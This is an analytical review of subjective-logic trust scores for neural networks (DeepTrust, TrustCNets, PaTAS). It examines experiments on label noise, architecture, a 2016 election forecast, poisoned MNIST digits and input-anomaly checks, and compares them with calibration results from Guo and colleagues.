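Someone must first assign an opinion to the training data. Cheng and colleagues give each example one opinion that covers both its input and its label, because the owner of a damaged example often can't tell which part is wrong. The trust calculation then follows the same order as the computation in an ordinary network.

**The forward opinion.** A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and adds a further number called a bias. DeepTrust does the same with opinions, using opinion multiplication for each product and averaging fusion for the sum:

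$$\omega_{\text{forward}}=\mathrm{fusion}(\omega_{w_1}\cdot\omega_{x_1},\;\omega_{w_2}\cdot\omega_{x_2},\;\dots,\;\omega_{\text{bias}})$$

The result becomes the input opinion for the next layer. The calculation does not use the numerical values of the inputs and weights, or the activation function, which makes a neuron's response non-linear. An input that barely affects the network's output therefore counts as much as one that determines it.

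**The backward opinion.** DeepTrust adds 1 to $r$ each time an output neuron's value is close enough to the label, and 1 to $s$ each time it isn't. These counts give an opinion on how well the output matches the labels. DeepTrust multiplies this opinion by the opinion about the labels to get the backward opinion.

To compute the network's opinion, DeepTrust fuses the forward and backward opinions of each output neuron, then fuses the results for all output neurons. It leaves out the hidden neurons at this stage because their opinions have already passed forward into the output layer, and including them would count them twice. The trust score is the projected probability of the final opinion.

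The weights begin with vacuous opinions, which change during training. A follow-up paper, *Trustworthiness Evaluation and Trust-Aware Design of CNN Architectures* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2022), states that DeepTrust assigns the output's backward opinion to every weight and bias. The match between outputs and labels therefore affects the score both directly and through the weights.

Suppose an output matched its label 90 times and differed from it 10 times. These counts give belief 90/102 = 0.882, disbelief 0.098 and uncertainty 0.020. With a base rate of 0.5, the projected probability is 0.892. If the labels are fully believed, with opinion (1, 0, 0, 0.5), multiplying the two opinions leaves the projected probability at 0.892. If the labels are fully uncertain, with opinion (0, 0, 1, 0.5), it falls to 0.892 × 0.5 = 0.446, and the resulting opinion has belief 0.294, disbelief 0.098, uncertainty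 0.608 and a base rate of 0.25.

The output therefore has some belief even though the labels had none, an effect the paper's title refers to. The multiplication rule guarantees it, because with base rates of 0.5, multiplying any opinion by a vacuous one keeps exactly a third of its belief. Cheng and colleagues, however, present it as an experimental finding that a network trained on completely uncertain data can still end up with some belief.

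The backward opinion estimates how often the output matches the label and the label is right, assuming that the two are independent. It can misjudge a network that has learned despite bad labels. If an image of a 4 has the label 9, DeepTrust counts a correct answer of 4 as evidence against the network, but would count a 9 from a network that memorised the wrong label as evidence in its favour.

### The handwritten-digit study

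Cheng and colleagues trained two networks on the MNIST digits. Both have 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and ten outputs. The shallow network, 784-1000-10, has one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. The deeper network, 784-500-500-10, splits the same number of neurons between two hidden layers. The researchers trained the networks in a single pass through the data, one image at a time, then repeated the training after altering the labels of 10% to 100% of the images. Images with intact labels had the opinion (1, 0, 0, 0.5), and those with altered labels had (0, 0, 1, 0.5).

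| Labels altered | Shallow: accuracy | Shallow: trust score | Deeper: accuracy | Deeper: trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.29% | 78.46% | 91.03% | 67.54% |
| 10% | 81.18% | 60.74% | 80.74% | 44.71% |
| 20% | 71.77% | 50.00% | 73.53% | 30.34% |
| 30% | 67.90% | 50.00% | 65.22% | 25.09% |
| 50% | 52.60% | 49.99% | 53.15% | 25.10% |
| 80% | 40.08% | 49.99% | 40.40% | 25.09% |
| 100% | 36.10% | 49.99% | 37.19% | 25.10% |

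With clean data, the deeper network is slightly more accurate, but its trust score is 11 points lower. Cheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy and trustworthiness are not necessarily correlated. They also call the shallow architecture robust and the deeper one frail, because the shallow one keeps twice as much trust when the data are bad. They suggest that developers use the trust score to choose between networks with similar accuracy.

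The accuracy figures do not support that contrast, because the deeper network does not lose more accuracy than the shallower one when labels are bad. The deeper network is more accurate at seven of the eleven damage levels, and the two never differ by more than four points.

The trust score also barely changes once 20% of the labels are damaged. Between 20% and 100% damage, the shallow network's accuracy falls by half while its score changes by 0.01 points, so a developer who saw a score of 50% could not tell whether a fifth of the labels were damaged or all of them.

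#### Where the plateaus may come from

The plateaus at 0.50 and 0.25 suggest an arithmetical cause. With the base rate of 0.5, a vacuous opinion has a projected probability of 0.5, so multiplying by such an opinion halves trust. One such multiplication per hidden layer would produce 0.50 for the network with one hidden layer and 0.25 for the network with two, whatever the networks had learned.

This is an inference from the numbers, since Cheng and colleagues do not derive the plateaus, and it does not explain everything. They report that belief settles near 0.5 and 0.25, whereas multiplying by a vacuous opinion turns much of the belief into uncertainty, as in the worked example. The shallow network also has two layers of weights, so one halving per layer would give 0.25 instead of 0.5. However, repeated multiplication evidently does shrink the numbers in their program. The opinions they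 publish for a different task, predicting an election, have base rates of 0.13, 0.03 and 0.01, although the data opinion there started with 0.5. Repeating the study with a base rate of 0.3 would be a simple test. If the plateaus moved to about 0.3 and 0.09, they would be a product of the arithmetic and would not be evidence about the digits or labels.

The plateaus also depend on the researchers' choice to treat the damaged labels as uncertain. They had altered these labels themselves, so they had good evidence that the labels were wrong, and disbelief would have described that better. In a smaller experiment of theirs, complete disbelief in the data reduced trust to zero. The shallow network's 50% trust at full damage therefore reflects the choice of uncertainty over disbelief.

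#### Why accuracy is 36% when every label is altered

The accuracies in the last row of the table, 36.10% and 37.19%, are also odd because they are higher than random labels should produce. If every label is changed to a random wrong digit, no training image has its true label, and a network trained on this data should score close to zero. If each new label is drawn at random from all ten digits, the labels carry no information, and accuracy should be about 10%.

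One possible explanation, though it is a guess, is that the program picked the images to damage with replacement, so it picked some more than once and others never. Drawing 60,000 times from 60,000 images this way leaves about $1/e$, or 37%, untouched. If the researchers also measured accuracy against the damaged labels, a network that still recognised 90% of the digits would score about 0.90 × 0.37 = 33%. For a nominal damage level $f$, the same reasoning predicts an accuracy of $e^{-f}$ times the clean accuracy. For the shallow network, that gives 55% at 50% damage and 41% at 80% damage, against reported values of 52.60% and 40.08%. All 20 reported accuracies for damaged data are within four percentage points of the formula's predictions.

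If the guess is right, the accuracy columns show agreement with bad labels, and the networks may have remained good at reading digits. This is plausible in theory because, when errors are spread evenly over ten classes, the true label remains the most common one until 90% of labels are wrong. Ouattara and colleagues later trained a similar network for 20 passes with half of the MNIST labels flipped, and it reached 82.8% test accuracy, compared with about 53% in the DeepTrust study. The longer training might account for some of that difference. Either way, the DeepTrust study is weak evidence of how much label noise lowers accuracy.

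### Varying the width and the depth

Cheng and colleagues then varied the architecture more systematically. They trained 20 networks with a single hidden layer of 100 to 2,000 neurons, and five networks with about 1,000 hidden neurons spread over one to five layers. They trained each network on clean data, on data with 10% damage, and on data with 20% damage.

With clean data, the trust score rose to 0.80 as width increased, with diminishing gains. With 10% damage, the highest score was 0.64. With 20% damage, the score stayed at 0.5 for every width up to 1,900 neurons and rose only at 2,000. Depth had a much stronger effect. The single-layer network had the highest trust score of the five at every damage level, but the two-layer network was the most accurate on clean data and at 20% damage. Cheng and colleagues advise developers with damaged data and limited resources to change the number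 of layers before the number of neurons.

The scoring rules alone would give shallow networks higher scores. The forward opinion is multiplied in every layer, and a product cannot have a higher projected probability than its factors, so adding layers tends to lower the score even if the network performs just as well. Width has no similar effect, because averaging fusion gives about the same result over 2,000 similar opinions as over 100. Ouattara and colleagues chose averaging fusion for their system for this reason. The gain from width on clean data probably comes from the counts $r$ and $s$, since the widest network was also the most accurate and a network that learns faster collects more matches in one pass. Experiments that measure errors directly are a better guide to whether depth itself makes a network more vulnerable to bad data.

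### Six opinions about the same data

To isolate the effect of the data opinion, Cheng and colleagues used a task that any network can learn. It has three inputs, and the correct output is 1 if either of the first two is 1. They trained one network with a single hidden neuron and another with ten, and scored each under six opinions about the same training data. All base rates were 0.5.

| Opinion about the data | Belief, disbelief, uncertainty | Projected probability | Trust score after training |
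|---|---|---|---|
| Full belief | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | Near the maximum |
| Full disbelief | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | Zero |
| Full uncertainty | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | Well above the next two |
| Neutral | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.5 | Lower |
| Evenly divided | ½, ½, 0 | 0.5 | Much lower |
| Mostly belief | ¾, ¼, 0 | 0.75 | Lower than, or similar to, full uncertainty |

(The last entry is vague because the paper describes the result in both ways.)

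The DeepTrust paper concludes that disbelief in the data damages trust the most, while uncertainty is "not always malicious". It recommends full uncertainty as the starting opinion when nobody knows how good a dataset is, and advises against discarding uncertain data.

Three of the six opinions have the same projected probability, 0.5, but they lead to different scores because fusion with other evidence changes an uncertain opinion more than a firm one. For the output with 90 matches and 10 misses, evenly divided labels and fully uncertain labels both give a projected probability of 0.446 after multiplication. However, the opinion based on uncertain labels has an uncertainty of 0.608, while the one based on evenly divided labels has an uncertainty of only 0.007. If each is then fused with a favourable opinion of belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1, belief rises to 0.81 for the uncertain labels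 but only to 0.47 for the evenly divided ones.

That behaviour is sensible when the opinions are accurate. If half the labels are known to be wrong, more evidence should not easily outweigh that fact. But it means the experiment demonstrates a property of the operators. Ouattara and colleagues say much the same about their own system, which uses the same multiplication rule. Distrust does more harm than uncertainty in their system partly because disbelief accumulates under this rule and never declines. This behaviour also means that a dataset's owner could get a higher score by declaring its quality unknown than by auditing it and reporting that half the labels are wrong.

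### When trust and accuracy rise together

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied only the training of a network with hidden layers of 4,000 and 2,000 neurons. They used NORB, a collection of object images. One pass through the data, one image at a time, gave an accuracy of 20.11%. One pass in batches of 128 images gave 47.23%, and many passes in batches gave 59.49%. The trust score was clearly highest after the longest training, and they report that trust and accuracy were positively correlated for this architecture.

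The method should produce this result because, with the architecture and the data opinion fixed, only the match between outputs and labels can change the score, and a more accurate network has more matches. The disagreements in the digit study appeared when the researchers changed the architecture or the data opinion, which affect the score separately from accuracy.

The NORB runs also tested whether calculating the score requires data recorded during training. Cheng and colleagues calculated it once from matches counted during training, and again from the finished network's answers to the training images. The two scores converged as the number of images grew, so one can approximate a finished network's score by running it on enough labelled examples, without any record of its training.

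### The 2016 election example

In the paper's best-known example, Cheng and colleagues trained a network on more than 7,000 state polls to predict whether Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump would win each state in the 2016 US presidential election. The network matched 63.96% of its training data and predicted a Clinton victory with 38 states and 426 electoral votes. DeepTrust gave the network a trust score of 0.38 and its prediction 0.21. A second network also used the polls' sample sizes and figures on each state's race, sex, education and income. It matched 67.66% of its training data and predicted a Trump victory with 36 states and 336 electoral votes. DeepTrust gave this network 0.71 and its prediction 0.50. Cheng and colleagues suggest that DeepTrust's scores could have served as a warning about the forecasts that favoured Clinton.

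It could not have done so before the vote, because the scores come from a validation step that used the actual election results as labels, with full belief. A network that predicted the wrong winner in many states had many mismatches and therefore a low score, so the first network's score only reflects errors already known from the results. Before the election, the only labels were the polls, and the networks differed by less than four percentage points on these. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of better data, because the second network had more inputs and a different architecture.

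In *How To Make AI Trustworthy*, an article for the University of Southern California, where the researchers worked, Blumenthal (2020) wrote that DeepTrust had found a "greater margin for error" in the prediction of a Clinton victory. Blumenthal does not mention that the calculation used the election result.

### Objections and stated limits

Ouattara and colleagues object to the way DeepTrust combines its operators. In subjective logic, fusion combines opinions from several sources about one statement, such as two customers' reviews of the same product, while multiplication combines opinions about different statements, such as one customer's views on two products. DeepTrust multiplies the opinion on each input by the opinion on its weight and then fuses the results as if they were all about the same statement, although $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ are different quantities. The output is still a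 valid opinion, with parts that sum to 1, but it is hard to say which statement it is about. A score of 0.78 is therefore not a 78% probability that an answer is right, or of anything else a user could check.

They also argue that Cheng and colleagues specify the calculation for only one layer, leaving its extension to deeper networks unclear. That is a little harsh, because Cheng and colleagues describe a procedure for several layers and write out the equations for a small example. But they say little about how weights in the hidden layers get their opinions, and according to Ouattara and colleagues, there is no public implementation. Without one, other researchers cannot easily find out what causes the plateaus.

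In their 2022 follow-up, Cheng and colleagues criticised DeepTrust for giving all weights the same opinion, and instead gave each weight its own opinion based on the corrections it receives in training. On VGG16, an image classifier, a modified DeepTrust gave much higher trust scores than the new method. Two reasonable ways of assigning opinions can therefore give the same network very different scores, and neither paper tests which score better predicts the network's later mistakes.

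The original paper acknowledges several limits. DeepTrust covers only networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, which excludes convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. It assumes that every observation counts for or against the network and makes no allowance for useless evidence. Most importantly, it needs opinions about the training data, which those who collect the data rarely supply. When these are missing, Cheng and colleagues propose assigning full uncertainty to every example. The calculation can then run, but the score contains no information about which data are bad.

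## Trust scores derived from training gradients

DeepTrust gives every weight in a network the same opinion, so its score cannot show which weights learned from good examples and which from bad ones. Two later methods try to distinguish them using gradients. For each weight, training computes a gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if the weight changed, and adjusts the weight in proportion to it. Both methods treat a small gradient as evidence for trusting a weight, because it suggests the weight has settled, and a large gradient as evidence against trusting it.

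Trust scores derived from training gradients can be misleading because gradients are small whenever a network fits its training labels, whether or not the labels are right. A network that has memorised wrong labels needs few further corrections, so it would look as trustworthy as one that learned from clean data if judged by its gradients alone.

### TrustCNets

In 2022, Cheng and colleagues used the idea for convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position of an image. A weight gets a favourable observation when its gradient is no larger than the average of all gradients, and an unfavourable one otherwise. The counts become an opinion in the usual way, and most of the remaining calculation follows DeepTrust. If the average is recomputed at each step, shrinking every gradient to a tenth of its size leaves all the counts unchanged. The opinions then depend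 on how unevenly gradient sizes are distributed across the weights, not on how close training is to finished.

Cheng and colleagues trained four small networks on a subset of ImageNet, and the more accurate ones mostly had higher trust scores. The best network had two convolutional layers, with an accuracy of 55.2% and a trust score of 0.551. The worst was a residual block, in which a shortcut carries the input past some of the layers. Its accuracy was 11.8% and its trust score was 0.069. But of two larger, well-known image classifiers, VGG16 had lower test accuracy than AlexNet and a higher trust score. Cheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy and trustworthiness need not be positively related, though one pair of networks is weak evidence for this. They do not check whether VGG16's higher trust score came with fewer failures of any kind.

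Elsewhere in the same paper, the trust score is nearly the same as accuracy. Across 16 pairs of average accuracy and trust from the main experiments with noisy images, the two never differ by more than 3.4 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because the score still includes a count of how often the outputs came close to the labels.

A TrustCNet uses a new kind of pooling layer. An ordinary max-pooling layer shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small window, while the new layer keeps the value with the most trust. When the researchers added noise at positions unknown to the network, this change raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.3% on MNIST and from 33.8% to 48.2% on CIFAR-10. On clean images, it lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Anyone can verify the improvement on noisy images, but its cause is unclear. The initial belief in each pixel was its brightness,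 so the layer may work more as an unusual noise filter than as a measure of reliability.

### How PaTAS computes trust

A more elaborate system by Ouattara and colleagues, PaTAS (Parallel Trust Assessment System), leaves the neural network unchanged and runs a second network of the same shape beside it. Each neuron has a counterpart called a trust node, which receives opinions about the neuron's inputs instead of the input values.

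The trust node first discounts each input opinion by the trust in the weight that the input passes through. If the weight's opinion has projected probability $P$ and the input's opinion is $(b,d,u)$, the result is

$$\bigl(Pb,\;\;Pd,\;\;1-P(b+d)\bigr)$$

For example, a weight with belief 0.6, disbelief 0.1, uncertainty 0.3 and a base rate of 0.5 has $P=0.75$. It turns an input opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) into (0.6, 0.075, 0.325). Doubt about the weight makes the output more uncertain, whereas the multiplication in DeepTrust would turn disbelief in the weight into disbelief in the output.

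The node then fuses the discounted opinions. Ouattara and colleagues had objected that DeepTrust fuses opinions about different things, so they make the opinions about the same thing. In their example, a network predicts an apartment's rent as 10 times its size plus 100 times its number of rooms, and they treat size and rooms as two sources of evidence about the description of the apartment as a whole. They list as a limitation that, as in DeepTrust, the trust calculation does not use the numbers 10 and 100.

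The discounting rule has three consequences that help in interpreting the experiments. A fully uncertain input always gives a fully uncertain output, however good the network is, and a fully trusted input always gives an output with zero disbelief. If nothing is known about the weights, so that $P=0.5$, a fully trusted input also loses half its belief in each layer of weights. A network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights, so its trust score is 0.25 before any training.

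During training, PaTAS updates the opinions about the weights after each batch:

1. It combines the opinions about the batch's labels into one.
2. For each neuron, it counts the incoming weights whose gradients are smaller than a threshold $\epsilon$ as favourable evidence and the others as unfavourable. If 700 of 784 incoming weights have small gradients, the neuron gets belief 0.89 and disbelief 0.11.
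3. It weakens this opinion according to the trust in the labels. Corrections towards wrong labels are no evidence about the neuron, so for that case PaTAS uses a vacuous opinion.
4. It fuses the result with the existing opinion about each incoming weight.
5. It multiplies each weight's opinion by a joint opinion about the weight's input and the labels, which takes the lower belief and the higher disbelief of the two.

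The gradient evidence therefore applies to a whole neuron, and opinions about the weights leading into it differ only because of the trust in their inputs. Ouattara and colleagues do not claim that an opinion about one weight measures that weight's reliability. They also accept that gradient size is an imperfect proxy, because the learning-rate schedule and the random choice of batches affect it too.

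The fourth and fifth steps affect the final score differently. Repeated fusion with a fixed opinion eventually halves the remaining difference with each batch, leaving about a thousandth of it after ten more batches. Fusion alone would therefore make the final score depend mainly on the end of training, while multiplication alone would let a disbelief of 0.01 in every batch grow to 0.99 in one pass through MNIST with batches of 128 images. Ouattara and colleagues prove that fusion alone converges, but leave open what happens when the two steps alternate. Taking the higher disbelief in the fifth step also makes distrust count for more than uncertainty. They defend this choice as deliberately cautious, which is reasonable for a warning system, but it means the experiments cannot establish that distrusted data are inherently worse for a network than uncertain data.

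To score a single prediction, PaTAS records which neurons the input activated and passes trust only through the matching nodes. It can also give more weight to stronger activations. Even two fully trusted inputs can therefore receive different scores from the same network.

### Data opinions, accuracy and width

In the first experiment, a network classified breast tumours from measurements of their cells. Ouattara and colleagues trained it with every combination of trusted, uncertain and distrusted features and labels, and corrupted the data to match. They added random noise to about 30% of the values of uncertain features and replaced the values of distrusted features with random ones. Uncertain labels contained random errors, and distrusted labels were all wrong.

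With distrusted data, trust quickly collapsed to zero. Accuracy was also close to zero, because a two-class network trained on entirely wrong labels learns to give the opposite answer. Trust and accuracy diverged slightly in the middle of the range. With uncertain features and trusted labels, the network had a trust score of 0.32 and an accuracy of 96%. Under a mixed opinion, with belief 0.25 and uncertainty 0.75, its trust score was higher, at 0.35, but its accuracy was lower, at 94%. Differences this small would matter little in practice. The low trust scores of such accurate networks are more striking.

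The second experiment varied the width of a digit classifier with one hidden layer. With uncertain opinions about the data, trust rose from 0.306 with 16 hidden neurons to 0.337 with 128. With trusted opinions, the network with 16 neurons scored 0.778. Switching from uncertain to trusted opinions therefore raised the score about 15 times as much as increasing the width eightfold. The scores for uncertain data were all close to 0.25, the score of a network whose weights are assigned no trust.

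The small effect of width may partly come from the threshold. Ouattara and colleagues repeated the comparison at three values of $\epsilon$, found the same order each time, and concluded that a fixed threshold does not explain the effect. But the gap between the narrowest and widest networks shrank from 0.072 at $\epsilon=0.02$ to 0.031 at 0.05 and 0.021 at 0.1. If narrow networks just have larger gradients, the gap should shrink like this as the threshold rises, because fewer of those gradients will exceed it.

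### The poisoned digits

The experiment with patched and mislabelled 6s and 9s is the strongest case for scoring single predictions. The researchers trained ten networks on these images, using a 4 × 4 patch, and scored the networks' predictions. They gave every input full trust except in the last row of the table.

| Input | Accuracy | Trust | Distrust | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 3 | 98.0% | 0.884 | 0 | 0.116 |
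| Clean 6 | 97.6% | 0.503 | 0 | 0.497 |
| Patched 6 | 1.0% | 0.503 | 0 | 0.497 |
| Patched 6, with the patch distrusted | 1.0% | 0.493 | 0.011 | 0.496 |

Clean 3s and clean 6s have nearly the same accuracy, but the trust score is 0.38 lower for the 6s. This gap is far larger than the standard deviation across the ten networks, which was 0.035 for the 6s and 0.001 for the 3s. The trust score therefore gives an owner a reason to examine the 6s that accuracy alone would not.

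However, the score is 0.503 for both clean and patched 6s, even though accuracy differs between them. Marking the patch pixels as distrusted lowers trust by only 0.01. The warning applies to the class as a whole, so it gives almost no help in deciding whether to accept a particular 6.

Much of the gap probably arises because the experimenters knew which labels they had flipped and marked them as distrusted in PaTAS. The parameter update then carried that distrust into the weights that recognise 6s. In a related set of runs with patches of several sizes, the network classified only 39.6% of 3s correctly when they carried the 4 × 4 patch, so the trigger had reduced accuracy on this class too. Trust in the 3s was still 0.895, because the experimenters had not flipped the labels of patched 3s and the update therefore had no distrust to carry into the weights.

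Ouattara and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they estimate the input opinions from data instead of supplying them. Trust was then 0.780 for the clean class and 0.499 for the poisoned one, compared with 0.871 and 0.559 in the matching run with supplied opinions. This answers only part of the objection, because the estimated opinions concern the pixels of the test image, while the weights still seem to reflect the distrust assigned to labels during training. A stronger test would train on the poisoned images with the same opinion about every label. If 6s still scored well below 3s, that would show that the poisoning can be detected from the gradients themselves.

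### Flipped labels

In another experiment, Ouattara and colleagues flipped a share $p$ of the MNIST labels without planting a trigger and scored each trained network with a fully trusted input.

| $p$ | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Trust | Trust when $p$ is supplied | Labels contradicting the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9% | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.7% | 0.841 | 0.682 | 0.951 | 9.9% |
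| 0.3 | 93.7% | 0.684 | 0.682 | 0.872 | 28.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 0.476 | 0.681 | 0.805 | 46.1% |

The confidence column is good evidence for the idealised calculation, in which a network that learns the noisy label frequencies has a confidence of $1-p$. The calculation predicts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the measured values are slightly lower. Accuracy falls much more slowly than confidence, so the networks become underconfident. The expected calibration error is at least the difference between accuracy and mean confidence, which is 0.11, 0.25 and 0.35 at the three flip rates.

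The trust score, by contrast, drops by about a third when 10% of labels are flipped and then stays flat at higher flip rates. Ouattara and colleagues call this a tripwire, because it shows that some labels are wrong but not how many, and they explain it by batch size. At $p=0.1$, the chance that a batch of 128 images contains no wrong label is about one in 700,000, so almost every batch produces the large corrections that count against the weights. If they are right, the score should decline gradually at much lower flip rates, because about 28% of batches would have only correct labels at $p=0.01$ and about 88% at $p=0.001$. The flip rates in the table are too high to show this.

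The drop may also come from the label opinions. Ouattara and colleagues describe the tripwire as working with uncertain opinions about the labels. But the clean network's score is the same in both trust columns, and in the second, a flip rate of zero means full trust in every label. If they scored the clean network with trusted labels and the others with uncertain ones, that difference could account for some or all of the drop. This is plausible because, in their other results, a network with 128 hidden neurons scored 0.989 when features and labels were both trusted and 0.337 when both were uncertain. Scoring the clean network with uncertain labels would settle the question, because a result near 0.68 would mean that clean data triggers the tripwire too.

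The second trust column declines steadily as $p$ increases, but for this column the researchers gave PaTAS the flip rate, as label opinions with belief $1-p$ and uncertainty $p$. An owner who already knows $p$ has little need for a score that reflects it. The last column gives the share of training labels that contradict the network's confident answers, which comes close to the true flip rate without using any trust opinions. Computing this share requires the training data, as Ouattara and colleagues point out. PaTAS has a real but narrow advantage here, because it can report on a network after its owner has deleted the data, provided that someone recorded the trust opinions first.

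None of these networks had memorised its labels. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other classes, a network that learned the label frequencies exactly would have a training loss of 0.54 at $p=0.1$, 1.27 at $p=0.3$ and 1.79 at $p=0.5$. A network that memorised every label would have a loss near zero. The actual losses were 0.42, 1.01 and 1.47, much closer to the values for learning frequencies than to zero. The experiment therefore doesn't test memorisation, the case in which gradient evidence should be most misleading. With longer training or a larger network, the gradients would shrink as the network fitted the wrong labels, and under the rules of PaTAS trust should rise again.

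### What the input check contributes

PaTAS also seems to detect unusual inputs very well, but most of this ability has nothing to do with trust in the network. It comes from a separate check on the pixels. From clean training images, the check computes each pixel's mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, with a lower limit on $\sigma_j$. A new image's pixel value $x_j$ then receives a conformity score:

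$$z_j=\frac{|x_j-\mu_j|}{\sigma_j},\qquad g_j=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\max(z_j-1,\,0)^2\right)$$

A pixel within one standard deviation of its mean scores 1, and one three standard deviations away scores 0.14. Pixels that hardly vary in the training data count for more. For example, the corners of MNIST images are almost always black, so a bright patch there stands out.

Ouattara and colleagues compared how well several methods distinguish normal inputs from abnormal ones. AUROC here measures how well a score ranks normal inputs above abnormal ones. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing images in the same format as the MNIST handwritten digits.

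| Method | Digits vs clothing | Clean vs corrupted digits | Clothing vs digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.481 |
| PaTAS with input check | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.781 |
| PaTAS without input check | 0.896 | 0.639 | not measured |
| Network's confidence | 0.883 | 0.631 | 0.805 |
| Nearest-neighbour comparison | 0.994 | 0.588 | 0.973 |

(The first class in each heading is the normal one. The nearest-neighbour method compares an input's internal representation in the network with those of training images.)

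In the first two tasks, the input check alone is perfect, and adding the rest of PaTAS makes it slightly worse. Without the check, PaTAS is about as good as the network's own confidence. In the third task, the network has learned clothing and the abnormal inputs are digits. Most digit pixels fall within the wide range of values in clothing pictures, so the check does no better than chance. PaTAS avoids this drop because it includes the network's confidence as one factor. On a convolutional network, though, its AUROC in this task was 0.201, so it usually gave the abnormal images more trust than the normal ones. Ouattara and colleagues report these results and recommend using the input check alone to find abnormal inputs of this kind.

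The check also found every patched digit (AUROC 1.000) without any information about the trigger, but it needed clean images to compute the pixel averages. When the averages came from the poisoned training set instead, the AUROC fell to 0.73 for one class and 0.67 for the other. An owner who suspects poisoning may well have only the poisoned set.

PaTAS did no better than confidence at the more common task of separating right answers from wrong ones. On clean digits, both had an AUROC of 0.979. On a test that included corrupted digits, confidence reached 0.974 and PaTAS 0.895. The corruption barely reduced accuracy, so lowering trust in the corrupted images mostly lowered trust in correct answers.

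Photographs are harder for the input check because an object can appear anywhere and every pixel varies widely. On traffic signs, the check's AUROC for corruption was 0.545, close to chance. On CIFAR-10, where corruption did cause errors, the full PaTAS score reached 0.732, compared with 0.723 for the check alone and 0.700 for confidence. This was the only corruption test in which the full score did best, and the margin was small.

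### Threshold and cost

Changing the threshold $\epsilon$ can change a trust score without changing the network. On MNIST, the score stayed at 0.989 for every threshold from 0.05 to 1, but fell to 0.573 at 0.001. On the breast cancer data, the score changed substantially between 0.01 and 0.1. Ouattara and colleagues suggest setting the threshold relative to the typical gradient early in training. They also advise owners to score a reference network of the same architecture under trusted opinions and to act only on drops from that level. This advice is sensible, but it rules out using the raw score to compare networks of different depths, which was one of the proposed uses of DeepTrust.

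PaTAS adds modest overhead when run on a trained network. It needs roughly three times the memory, because it stores an opinion for every weight, and takes 0.43 milliseconds per batch on a data-centre chip. Running it during training cuts the speed from 2,200 steps per second to about 7. The researchers attribute this slowdown to their software and instead calculate trust after training, from recorded gradients. They tested fully connected and small convolutional networks, and leave transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, to future work.

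### Opinions about calibration and about labels

Subjective logic can also summarise calibration. One such method sorts predictions into clusters with similar probabilities, forms an opinion for each cluster, and fuses them into one. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, recalibrating the networks improved the resulting trust. Unlike expected calibration error, the opinion can show how much evidence there was. With the usual conversion from counts, a cluster of 20 predictions has an uncertainty of 0.09 and a cluster of 2,000 has 0.001, while expected calibration error treats the gap between confidence and accuracy as exact in both. Like expected calibration error, though, the method would probably give a good score to a network that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence.

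PaTAS, like DeepTrust, needs a source for its opinions about the data. *Quantifying Dataset Trustworthiness from Labeling Bias Using Subjective Logic*, by Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, derives these opinions from disagreement between the people who labelled the data. It uses CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. If 46 of 50 annotators choose the majority label, the label gets belief 46/52 = 0.885, disbelief 0.077 and uncertainty 0.038.

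Average belief rose with the number of annotators per image, from 0.69 with five to 0.80 with ten, 0.87 with 20 and 0.92 with 50. Average disbelief stayed between 0.02 and 0.04, so nearly all the increase came from a fall in uncertainty, as it should. Even complete agreement among five people gives a belief of only 5/7, or 0.71. Datasets with one label per example are common. In such a dataset, every example would get a belief of 0.33 and an uncertainty of 0.67, so the opinions could not single out suspicious examples.

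Ouattara and colleagues also report a correlation of −1.00 between belief and disagreement, and present it as a sign that belief is a reliable indicator. But with a fixed number of annotators, belief is the number who chose the majority label divided by a constant, so the correlation had to be −1.00. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct label. If all 50 people mistake a blurred picture of a cat for a dog, the label "dog" gets a belief of 0.96. Opinions of this kind can be used to identify examples that people find ambiguous, but not errors that annotators share.

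Gradients can also be used to form opinions when there are no repeated labels. Cheng and colleagues trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images and scored test examples by the size of the gradients each produced. Average trust was 0.66 for clean examples, 0.54 for mislabelled ones, and between 0.48 and 0.51 for images altered to fool the network. Random noise scored 0.61, closer to the clean examples than to the mislabelled ones. Cheng and colleagues present the averages as a starting point and do not claim that the method can detect attacks. The method also requires a network trained on clean data, which an owner with a doubtful dataset may not have.

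## Experiments on networks trained with clean data

Computed trust scores often fall because somebody has declared the data doubtful. Experiments on standard public datasets test whether a network can also be accurate but untrustworthy when nobody has damaged the data. These datasets are still not free of errors, since large public collections usually contain some ordinary labelling mistakes. Most of the experiments measure trust by expected calibration error (ECE). In 2017, the newer and more accurate image networks had a higher ECE than an older design, but by 2021 some of the most accurate networks were also among the best calibrated.

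### Overconfidence in the networks of 2017

The earlier finding comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues at Cornell University. They compared LeNet-5, a five-layer design from 1998, with much deeper networks such as the 110-layer ResNet-110. CIFAR-100, one of their datasets, has 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. The last column of the table gives the ECE after temperature scaling.

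| Network | Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-100 | 55.1% | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-40 | CIFAR-100 | 73.6% | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth | CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 0.127 | 0.010 |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 84.4% | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 0.046 | 0.008 |
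| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 77.7% | 0.055 | 0.019 |

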